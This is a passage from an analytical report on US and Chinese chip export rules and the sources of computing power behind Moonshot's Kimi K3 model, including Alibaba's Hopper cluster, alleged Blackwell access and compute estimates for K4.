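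Very few licensed H200s had arrived in China by the time Moonshot announced K3. Two days earlier, on 14 July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement also covered Hong Kong.

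Sales then rose quickly. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, but Moonshot can't have trained K3 on any that arrived in August or later. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

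### China's own restrictions

In practice, Chinese companies also need their own government's consent to buy Nvidia chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. That November, Beijing reportedly told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the H200 as Washington was moving to allow its export. Later that month, Beijing reportedly approved a first batch for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

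Beijing did much of this through private instructions to companies, so it's hard to know exactly what it forbids at any given time. Its reluctance probably helps explain why so few H200s had arrived by July. The $2.4 billion of later sales suggests it relaxed its position, though perhaps only for some buyers.

These restrictions mostly concern new purchases and don't seem to stop Alibaba from using the Nvidia chips it already has or renting them to Moonshot. But anyone who brings chips into China without declaring them breaks Chinese customs law as well as American export law.

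### Can a Chinese company buy the chips abroad?

The original 2022 rule depended on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could still buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips will be.

This requirement became less clear in 2025. In January, the Biden administration moved part of it into a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Exporters could take this to mean they no longer needed a licence to sell to Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

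The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified the existing rules. By then, according to a claim in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), Chinese-owned subsidiaries had already acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. Under the guidance, genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice".

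There is also some doubt about which companies count as Chinese. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that the guidance doesn't specify whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". That could matter if, for example, Alibaba and a local partner jointly owned a data centre.

### Why is renting different from buying?

When a company rents a chip remotely, it sends data to the chip and receives the results, but the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers chips that it would have needed a licence to sell them.

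In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has suggested that this warning applies to Alibaba's agreement with Moonshot.

The distinction is awkward for AI, because a rented H200 does as much computation as one the customer owns. The distinction still has some practical value, since the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer if the US government insists, whereas a chip in China is much harder to get back. But a developer needs a large cluster for only a few months to train a model, so it may finish before anyone cuts off its access.

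In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. The bill, which then went to the Senate, would let BIS control remote access directly. In June, ChinaTechNews (2026) reported on a separate Senate proposal to blacklist Chinese companies that illegally access American AI technology to build rival products. That proposal is about distillation and would not change the rules on renting chips.

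The Commerce Department tightened the rules with a regulation that took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the regulation as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The regulation still controls the movement of chips, but whether a licence is needed now also depends on who will use them remotely. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

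"Significant" means a combined score of more than 12 million, either at one data centre or across several that work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or H800s would reach that limit, and a cluster of 20,000 would be about 26 times over it. However, the H20 appears to fall just outside the chip categories the regulation covers, so a cluster of H20s might not be covered.

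Data centres that already rented out this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The text refers to data centres "wherever located", which, read literally, could include Alibaba's own in China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as data centres in third countries.

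### How could Alibaba have obtained the chips?

The table shows who would have broken US export rules in each of the more likely cases. It uses the rules as they stood in July 2026, before the new limits on remote access.

| Source of the chips | Seller | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s sold to China before 23 October 2023 | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
| H20s, with a licence if the date required one | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
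| Licensed H200s in China | No breach if it met the conditions | No breach if it met the conditions | No breach |
| Smuggled H100s or H200s | Breach | Breach if it knew | Breach if it knew |
| Chips rented from a non-Chinese owner abroad | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Chips an Alibaba subsidiary bought abroad after 17 November 2023 without a licence | Breach | Breach | Breach only if it knew |

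The simplest explanation is that the chips were H800s. Alibaba reportedly had many of them by 2024, and the later rule didn't make it illegal to keep using chips that were already in China. Alibaba would have needed a licence to sell its H800s to Moonshot, even if both companies and all the chips were in China. Renting them out avoided that requirement.

The October 2022 rule also required a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled chips if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a machine that fits into about 1,200 cubic metres and can do at least 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. An H800 can do about 67 trillion, so around 3,000 of them would be enough. A dense cluster of 20,000 Hoppers could easily qualify, even if they were all H20s. But BIS would have to show that the seller knew what the customer was going to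 build.

H20s would also be easy to explain, since Nvidia sold them in China without a licence for more than a year. If Alibaba had enough of them, it could have supplied Moonshot without obtaining restricted chips on the black market. But training would have taken longer, because H20s are much slower.

Licensed H200s are much less likely. If only "minimal" numbers had reached China by 14 July, they can't have made up a 20,000-chip cluster that trained K3. So if Bloomberg's sources were right about the H200, most of the chips must have been outside China or entered it without a licence.

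There is no public evidence that the Alibaba cluster contains smuggled chips. If it does, the main offenders would be the exporter and any dealers who knowingly helped, for example by giving a false destination on the paperwork. Alibaba would also be liable if it knowingly bought them. Moonshot might know little about the chips' history, since cloud customers don't normally see purchase records. Later permission to sell the H200 wouldn't make an earlier illegal shipment lawful.

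The rental case is the most open to legal argument. Suppose a Malaysian company bought H200s legally and rented them to Alibaba, which let Moonshot use them. On Wiley's account of the law, none of the three would have needed a licence for the remote access before November 2026. The government may disagree. Morrison Foerster writes that the new regulation makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS could argue, for example, that a data centre operator that bought chips specifically to serve Alibaba bought them "for" a Chinese company, the word used in the May guidance.

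The answer would be clearer if Alibaba's own subsidiary in Malaysia had bought the H200s. Both the seller and the subsidiary would have needed BIS's approval, which BIS would probably have refused. BIS's position is that this requirement applied throughout the confusion of 2025 and 2026, though the two companies might say they had misunderstood the rules. H100s that the subsidiary had bought in Singapore or Malaysia before 17 November 2023 would have been legal.

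H800s or H20s in China fit the public evidence best. They are consistent with Alibaba's denial and with the chips it is known to have stocked, and very few H200s were licensed. If the cluster used H800s or H20s in China, Moonshot's use of it and Alibaba's supply of it were probably both legal. The separate allegations about Blackwell chips raise different questions, because the January 2026 opening doesn't cover chips that fast.

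### Does Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list matter?

ChinaTechNews reported in June 2026 that the US Defense Department had recently added Alibaba to its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy and is not a trade ban. Since 30 June 2026, the department has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it will also be barred from buying their products or services through other suppliers.

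The listing doesn't bar Americans from selling chips to Alibaba, using its cloud or owning its shares. It also doesn't stop Alibaba from renting chips to Moonshot. Restrictions on exports and investment come from other lists, such as the Entity List.

The Pentagon listing could still make new chips harder to get. An exporter applying for an H200 licence has to certify that the sale doesn't break the controls on military users, and officials may examine that claim more closely when the buyer is on the list. But that would affect only new applications, not chips that Alibaba had already obtained legally.

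## Did Moonshot also use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips?

Moonshot probably used some Blackwell chips while developing K3, but nobody has published evidence of how many or for which part of the work. The claim comes from a White House official and from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and Bloomberg. Documents about another Blackwell rental, inside China, became public in November 2026. Moonshot disputes them, and the rental contract dates from after K3's release.

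### What did the White House allege?

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on X on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Quartz (2026). In the same post, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

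The GB300 combines Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia-designed general-purpose processor. Nvidia's partners began delivering GB300 systems in the summer of 2025, early enough for Moonshot to have used some to train K3.

Acquiring servers is legally different from accessing chips. A Chinese company needed a US licence to buy GB300s and was very unlikely to get one, but renting them from a foreign owner in Thailand was probably legal at the time. Kratsios didn't say where the acquired servers were. The word "likely" also leaves some doubt about what Moonshot did with the chips, and the sentence about chips doesn't mention K3.

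Some coverage didn't preserve these distinctions. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* attributes to Kratsios the claim that Moonshot trained K3 in a Thai data centre. A Quartz subheading places the acquired servers in Thailand. In *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash*, Saleem (2026) first wrote that Kratsios had "solid evidence", then changed this to "information" to match Kratsios's revised description.

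Kratsios published no evidence for the claims, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The government may have intelligence or company records that it can't release. But Kratsios also didn't give the number of chips, any dates or the data centre's name, so outsiders have very little to check.

### How did the companies and governments respond?

Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The disagreement that Stan's article attributes to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was about whether to ban Chinese open models. He opposed a ban and called models like Kimi "excellent", which doesn't tell us whether Moonshot had GB300s.

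The Chinese embassy in Washington didn't respond at first either, but its spokesperson Liu Chang later called the accusations "completely baseless", according to Thairath Online's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Startup Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic’s AI Model Technology* (2026). The reported remarks are mostly about intellectual property and don't address the chips specifically. The Chinese government also may not know what hardware a private company rents abroad.

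The Thai government doesn't seem to have answered the accusation in public. Before the accusation, Thailand's Board of Investment had agreed to work with the customs department against chip smuggling to China. According to The Nation Thailand, the agreement followed unconfirmed reports that companies in Thailand were re-exporting Nvidia chips. Customs checks can catch chips that leave the country, but they can't stop a Chinese company from using chips in a Thai data centre over the internet.

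### What did The Information report?

About a week after Kratsios's post, The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, "including the most advanced Blackwell ones". It cited three people with knowledge of the matter and presented their account as confirming part of Kratsios's statement. Two of them also said Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for future models.

This is the best evidence that Blackwell chips were used for K3, because it names both the model and the use. It adds more to Kratsios's post if the three people were Moonshot employees or suppliers, who would have known about the hardware firsthand, than if they were US officials, who might have been repeating the same information that Kratsios had.

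*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Moonshot used two Chinese firms that had Blackwell chips in their data centres. In the headline, Ferreira also accuses Moonshot of getting around Chinese import controls, which makes sense only if some of the chips were in China. If so, Moonshot had a source of Blackwell chips besides Thailand.

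The Information's word "including" doesn't specify how much of K3's training used Blackwell chips. Moonshot could have used them for most of it or for one small stage. Either could fit Bloomberg's report that Alibaba's Hoppers provided a key portion of Kimi's computing power.

### The channel through Southeast Asia

Bloomberg's 31 July story, mainly about the Alibaba agreement, also covered Blackwell chips. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had a channel to access them through Southeast Asia, but didn't specify whether it rented or bought them.

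This source seems closer to the company than Kratsios is, which makes it more likely that Moonshot had access. But the reported confirmation doesn't cover how many chips there were, when Moonshot first used them, or whether it used them for K3. The person could also be one of The Information's three sources. The Next Web's summary names Thailand, but its account of the source's remarks mentions only Southeast Asia, so the Thailand detail seems to come from Kratsios.

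Moonshot seems more likely to have rented Blackwell chips than bought them. It already rented its Hoppers, so it had little reason to take the legal risk of owning GB300s abroad. It was also still looking for remote access months later. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had given up a deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That report is only indirect evidence of how Moonshot was accessing the chips in July, and it doesn't contradict Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had also acquired some servers.

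### The B300 servers in Qingyang

On 10 November 2026, Bloomberg described financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China with one of the country's national computing hubs. According to Stan, the documents showed that Moonshot signed a contract in August to rent the servers for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million).

Super Micro, an American company, made the servers. Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the Chinese spirit Maotai, and had recently moved into AI. The documents don't show how that company got them. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to pay for the servers, using them and the Moonshot contract as security.

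Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy. It denied doing any business with the servers' owner, and said it had neither joined in the financing nor agreed to it. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and get no support from it, and Super Micro said it does no business with them. Nvidia's and Super Micro's statements could be true even if the servers are real, because the chips could have passed through several dealers first. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

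After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected a mistake, or removed the name of a real customer that wanted to avoid publicity.

The documents are more specific than anything else published about Moonshot and Blackwell chips, but they come from a loan, and a borrower has a reason to show its bank a large contract with a famous customer. The promised rent was more than twice the loan amount. However, banks normally check such contracts, and inventing one would be fraud.

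The price is also strange, at about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% more than the US rate. At the US rate, the same rental would have cost about $14 million. Moonshot might have paid that much because B300s are hard to find in China, or the figure in the documents might be inflated. The published summary doesn't give the length of the contract.

Even if the documents are accurate, they don't support the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips, because the contract was signed in August and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot could have used the servers for its October update, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The servers also aren't the GB300 model that Kratsios described. They are B300 servers, which use general-purpose processors from a company other than Nvidia.

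### How much could the 32 servers do?

Super Micro's standard B300 server has eight GPUs, so 32 servers would have 256, or about 1.3% of 20,000. (Nvidia counted 16 per server in some of its early material, because each B300 consists of two large pieces of silicon.)

Each B300 is much faster than a Hopper chip. Nvidia gives it a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 2.3 times the H200's. How the servers compare with the Alibaba cluster therefore depends on which Hoppers Alibaba supplies:

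| If Alibaba's 20,000 chips are | 256 B300s have the peak speed of | Share of the Alibaba cluster |
|---|---|---|
| H200s or H800s | about 580 of them | 2.9% |
| H20s | about 3,900 of them | 19% |

The 256 chips would be far too few to pretrain a model like K3. At 35% utilisation, they would take almost three years to train on 30 trillion tokens.

The B300 servers would be more useful for running K3. Its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes in 4-bit format, and eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so each server could hold a full copy. NVIDIA tested the finished model on eight GB300s, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors. Moonshot was short of computing power for its users after K3 came out, so it might have wanted the servers for this. It could also have used them for experiments and to generate text for reinforcement learning.

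### Which part of K3's training could Blackwell chips have done?

Kratsios didn't say how many chips were involved, so his accusation could describe anything from minor help to most of K3's training. Nvidia usually sells GB300s in racks of 72 GPUs, each with a peak of about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second. The table shows how long different numbers of racks would take to pretrain K3 on 30 trillion tokens at 35% utilisation. For comparison, 20,000 H200s would take 31 days.

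| GB300 racks | GPUs | Same peak speed as | Time to pretrain K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 180 H200s | 9 years |
| 10 | 720 | 1,800 H200s | 11 months |
| 100 | 7,200 | 18,000 H200s | 5 weeks |

Moonshot could have done most of the pretraining on Blackwell chips only if it had thousands of them. Tencent Technology guessed that Moonshot lacked large Blackwell installations, which is weak evidence that it didn't, but Moonshot would have had good reason to keep a large Thai cluster secret.

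Splitting one pretraining run between Alibaba's Hoppers and Blackwell chips in another country would also have been very difficult. After each batch, the two sites would have to combine their gradients, which take up about 11 terabytes for K3. Sending them over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, for example, would take 15 minutes. If K3's batches were as large as K2's, about 67 million tokens, 20,000 H200s would finish each one in about six seconds. Researchers have developed methods that exchange data much less often, but there is no sign that Moonshot used them for K3. Moonshot therefore probably did nearly all of K3's pretraining at one site, on one generation of chips.

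Reinforcement learning is easier to divide. One group of chips can generate the model's attempts at tasks while another uses those attempts to adjust the parameters. The first group periodically needs an updated copy of the model and sends back mostly text. With 4-bit weights, a copy would take about two minutes to send over the same connection. Blackwell chips are also well suited to generating text because they have more memory than Hoppers, read it faster and can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers.

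Moonshot may have pretrained K3 on Hoppers and used Blackwell chips for reinforcement learning or experiments. This would fit both The Information's report and Bloomberg's, but no source has said the work was divided this way. It's also possible that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Blackwells and used Hoppers for the rest, particularly if most of Alibaba's chips are H20s, which would have taken months to pretrain K3. If Moonshot had 20,000 H200s or H800s for several months, it didn't need Blackwell chips at all.

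The claim with the strongest evidence is that Moonshot had some access to Blackwell chips by July 2026. Kratsios, The Information's sources and Bloomberg's source all support it. Moonshot also likely used some of these chips to train K3, but the evidence for this comes mainly from The Information's three unnamed sources. Only Kratsios has claimed that Moonshot acquired its own GB300 servers. The Qingyang documents would show that Moonshot could get Blackwell chips inside China if they are accurate, but they add almost no evidence about K3.

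### Has the US government taken action?

In late July 2026, a BIS spokesperson confirmed that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. An administration official described discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary, according to The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

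BIS doesn't seem to have announced any findings by early December, and there is no public sign that it has put Moonshot on the Entity List. This is only weak evidence in Moonshot's favour, because export investigations are often long and mostly confidential, and officials may have diplomatic reasons to delay a decision. Thairath Online reported in July that President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in September, and that analysts expected the case to come up in the two countries' negotiations.

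The government tightened the rules on remote access in November. The new rules apply to Chinese companies generally, so they aren't a finding against Moonshot. They make it much harder for Moonshot to rent Blackwell chips in countries such as Thailand, whether or not it used any there for K3.

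## Where could the computing power for Moonshot's next model come from?

Moonshot will probably train its next model mainly on Hopper chips in China, and use Chinese chips and other companies' clouds to serve more of its users. It would rather have Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but those became harder to get in autumn 2026.

Bloomberg reported in July that Moonshot was seeking more chips to train its next model. Rooprai's summary doesn't specify the kind, but The Next Web says they were Blackwells. Two days earlier, Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) had identified the model as Kimi K4 and described it as significantly larger than K3. None of these accounts gives the number of chips Moonshot wanted.

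### How short of chips is Moonshot?

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July, three days after it announced K3. Demand had nearly reached its capacity within 48 hours. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "Our GPUs are feeling it." Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

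Moonshot was already short of computing power in 2024, according to *KIMI之殇* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Its writer remembers a dinner that year at which a Moonshot co-founder turned down paying business customers because of the shortage.

Training and answering users compete for the same chips. Moving chips from a pretraining run to serve users on a busy evening would slow or pause the run. Reinforcement learning is more flexible, but it consists largely of generating text, so it needs the same kind of capacity as answering users. A successful model makes the conflict worse, because it attracts more users just as the company wants to start training the next model.

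We can roughly estimate how many chips Moonshot needs to serve its users from its revenue, which Sacra puts at an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026. If all of that came from text generated by Moonshot's current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $10 per million tokens, Moonshot would be generating 100 trillion tokens a year. At 10% utilisation, it would need about 6,700 H200s. If the revenue came instead from reading users' prompts, at $2 per million tokens and 40% utilisation, it would need about 8,300.

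Moonshot's revenue target for the end of the year is twice as high, and meeting it would take 13,000 to 17,000 H200s, or most of a cluster the size of Alibaba's. The real number could be several times higher or lower. Moonshot can use fewer chips by reusing its work on prompts it has already processed, but it needs more to serve free users and handle its busiest hours.

Some subscribers complained in October that K3.1 Pro used up their allowance after a few complex tasks, which suggests that Moonshot was still short of computing power. *KIMI之殇* reports that one developer compared two subscriptions at 699 yuan ($105) a month and calculated that the old plan had provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one. But Moonshot also cut its prices per token by about a third, which a company badly short of chips would normally avoid. It may have found a cheaper way to run the model or needed to compete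 with cheaper Chinese models.

### How many chips would K4 need?

"Significantly larger" could mean many things. If, for example, K4 had twice as many active parameters as K3 and Moonshot trained it on 60 trillion tokens, twice the middle estimate for K3, pretraining would take four times as much arithmetic, or about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how many chips could do this in 60 days.

| Chip | Assumed utilisation | Chips needed |
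|---|---|---|
| H20 | 60% | 163,000 |
| H200 or H800 | 35% | 42,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 35% | 16,500 |

Moonshot could use fewer chips if it trained for longer. Training would take about four months on 20,000 H200s or H800s, but well over a year on 20,000 H20s. Memory is a smaller obstacle. If K4 had twice K3's total parameters, about 550 H200s could hold everything that training has to store for each parameter.

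### Alibaba and other Chinese clouds

The simplest option would be for Moonshot to rent more chips from Alibaba, because Moonshot already runs its software there and Alibaba profits from both the rent and its stake in Moonshot. There is no public evidence that the agreement has grown since July. To reach 42,000 chips, Alibaba would have to find another 22,000 while also training its own Qwen models.

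Some of these could be licensed H200s. Finviz's *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model* cites a Reuters report that China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s in January. Nvidia's sales of licensed Hoppers in the quarter that ended in October would amount to perhaps 80,000 chips, a fifth of that number. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, so Moonshot would have to rent chips already in China, and an extra 22,000 would be more than a quarter of the 80,000.

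Tencent is the most obvious alternative to Alibaba, since it also owns part of Moonshot and has a large cloud business. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that rents out computing power, invested in Moonshot's May funding round, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). China Mobile might become a supplier, although nobody has reported such a deal. Any new capacity it provided would probably not use Nvidia chips, given Beijing's reported instructions to state-funded data centres.

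All these companies have other customers to serve. Chinese AI models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to official research that *KIMI之殇* cites.

### Data centres abroad

Renting abroad was Moonshot's best chance of getting Blackwell chips in large numbers, and it reportedly already had a channel through Southeast Asia. At an illustrative $4 per chip per hour, the $150 million from the Indonesian deal that it dropped in November would be enough to rent about 4,300 Blackwells for a year. If they were GB300s, their combined peak speed would be about the same as that of 11,000 H200s, which is more than half that of the Alibaba cluster if it consists of H200s.

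The US rule from November makes another deal like this difficult, because a few hundred Blackwell chips reach its limit for "significant" computing power. The same limit applies to the capacity Moonshot is seeking in Europe. Moonshot could still rent smaller numbers of chips to serve users or run experiments, but not enough to pretrain K4.

Foreign clouds can also help without renting chips to Moonshot. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. Sacra adds that Moonshot wanted up to 30%, but warns that the talks don't mean anyone has signed. With such a deal, the American companies would serve some of Moonshot's foreign users on their own Blackwells, leaving more of Moonshot's chips for training. Moonshot would earn less from each of these users, but since it earns more abroad than in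 China, the deal could free a considerable number of chips.

### Can Chinese chips train Kimi?

Chinese chips can already run Kimi, but there is little evidence that Moonshot could train K4 on them. DIGITIMES reported that Huawei's Ascend processors supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, and Alibaba's Zhenwu did too. Such support normally means that the finished model runs on the chip. It doesn't show that anyone trained K3 on these chips, or could have.

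The Zhenwu version of MoonEP that Moonshot is preparing is more relevant to training, but MoonEP is also useful for running a model, so the new version doesn't show whether Moonshot will train its next model on Zhenwu chips.

In early November, Moore Threads, another Chinese chipmaker, got K3.1 Pro to answer text and image prompts on its MTT S5000 chip, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程完成3万亿级参数Kimi-K3.1 Pro适配 支持文本与图片推理* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程完成Kimi K3.1 Pro训练适配* (2026) reports that eleven days later the company announced that the chip could also train the model. The company's software divides the model's parameters among many chips and combines their gradients after each batch.

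These are the basic steps of training, but the announcement gives no speed, number of chips or length of run. Adapting K3.1 Pro with a small amount of new data takes the same steps as pretraining a model from scratch, but far less computing power. The claim comes from Moore Threads itself, and there is no sign that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on Moore Threads chips.

Huawei is a more likely supplier at the scale K4 would need. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 series at a peak of about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the H200's. If the ratio is the same for 16-bit numbers and the chips achieve the same utilisation, the K4 example would take about 84,000 of them. According to *KIMI之殇*, DeepSeek reportedly plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend chips, so a cluster that size is conceivable. But DeepSeek's order would also use up much of the supply. The essay says China's production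 of chips, fast memory and packaging (the step that joins the two) still limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can deliver.

Moonshot would also have to rewrite much of its training software, since its published KDA code runs only on Nvidia chips. Changing hardware while racing to release K4 would be risky. Moving user requests to Chinese chips is much easier, because a fault there slows some answers instead of spoiling a months-long training run.

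### What can Moonshot afford?

Moonshot has enough money to train K4. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 and $3.5 billion in July, and closed another round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion. (The July valuation appears as $31.5 billion in Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) and as $35 billion elsewhere. The difference is exactly the $3.5 billion raised, so the lower figure is probably the value before the new money.)

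At $2 per chip per hour, using 42,000 H200s for 60 days would cost about $120 million. The research around the final run would cost much more. If the run made up 12% of Moonshot's spending on research computing, as at Z.ai, that spending would total about $1 billion.

That assumes normal prices, and scarce chips can cost far more. In the disputed documents about B300 servers in Qingyang, the rent is about 4.5 times the US rate. If Moonshot had to pay a similar premium for all its research, the bill would rise to about $4.5 billion, most of what it raised in May and July. Its competitors also have money to spend. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising 80 to 100 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion to $15 billion).

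Moonshot's revenue covers a growing part of the cost. Sacra's estimate of that revenue more than tripled between June and August, to about $83 million a month. Much of the money must go towards the chips used to serve paying users.

The planned Hong Kong listing would bring in more, but reports have conflicted about when it will happen:

- **July:** Moonshot told investors it could list within six months, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).
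- **3 August:** Moonshot denied a report that it might file its application that month, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面回应港股IPO传闻* (2026).
- **8 August:** 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, cited two Financial Times sources who thought the listing might not happen until 2027 and a third who thought it could be sooner.
- **2 September:** Moonshot filed confidentially, according to DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), an AI-generated bulletin. China Money Network also reports the filing, and gives a target of $3 billion.
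- **4 September:** 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) reported a listing before the end of the year, to raise up to $5 billion.
- **October:** Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gave the first quarter of 2027.

The August denial is consistent with the September filing, since Moonshot denied only that it would file in August. The best estimate for the listing is now early 2027, which Stan repeated in November. The listing was delayed partly because Moonshot had raised dollars through a company outside China and had to move its legal home to the mainland before Chinese regulators would approve the listing. Any money it raises will probably come too late for the early work on K4.

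### What has Moonshot released since K3?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, or early on 24 October in China, and released the weights by its deadline of 4 November. The model is an upgrade of K3 and has the same number of parameters, 2.8 trillion. Moonshot didn't repeat the pretraining, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company used "substantially larger post-training compute", mostly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. It also reports improvements to the software that schedules the model's attempts and runs the sandboxes. But in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the announcement a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot doesn't seem to have disclosed which chips it used or how many.

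The extra training could have occupied a large cluster for much of the autumn. In the earlier example for K3, reinforcement learning took 20,000 H200s about 25 days. Three times as much would take them about 75 of the 99 days between the two releases. That example uses an invented length for each attempt, so it shows only that this was possible.

*Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro about 55 points and K3 about 44. K3 had scored 57 in July, so the index has evidently changed since then. Improving an existing model with reinforcement learning suits a company that is short of chips, because the work is easier to divide among different sites and types of chip than pretraining is. But companies with plenty of chips also release upgrades like this, so K3.1 Pro isn't strong evidence of a shortage.

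The same article reports that Moonshot still plans to make its next flagship larger and is also developing a cheaper "Flash" model. If Flash can take over users' simpler requests, Moonshot will need fewer chips to answer them. As of early December, Moonshot doesn't seem to have announced a release date for K4 or a new computing contract large enough to train it. If the Alibaba chips are H200s or H800s, Moonshot may not need a new contract, because it could use those chips to pretrain a model like the K4 in the example in about four months, provided it can serve its users on other chips.

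## What does the case show about US chip export controls?

The US export controls didn't stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from making a model only a few months behind the best American ones. But Moonshot had far fewer chips than its American competitors, and ran short within days of K3's launch. Some people conclude that the controls failed, and others that they work. Others think K3 owes more to copying Claude, or give most of the credit to Moonshot's training methods.

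### Have the controls failed?

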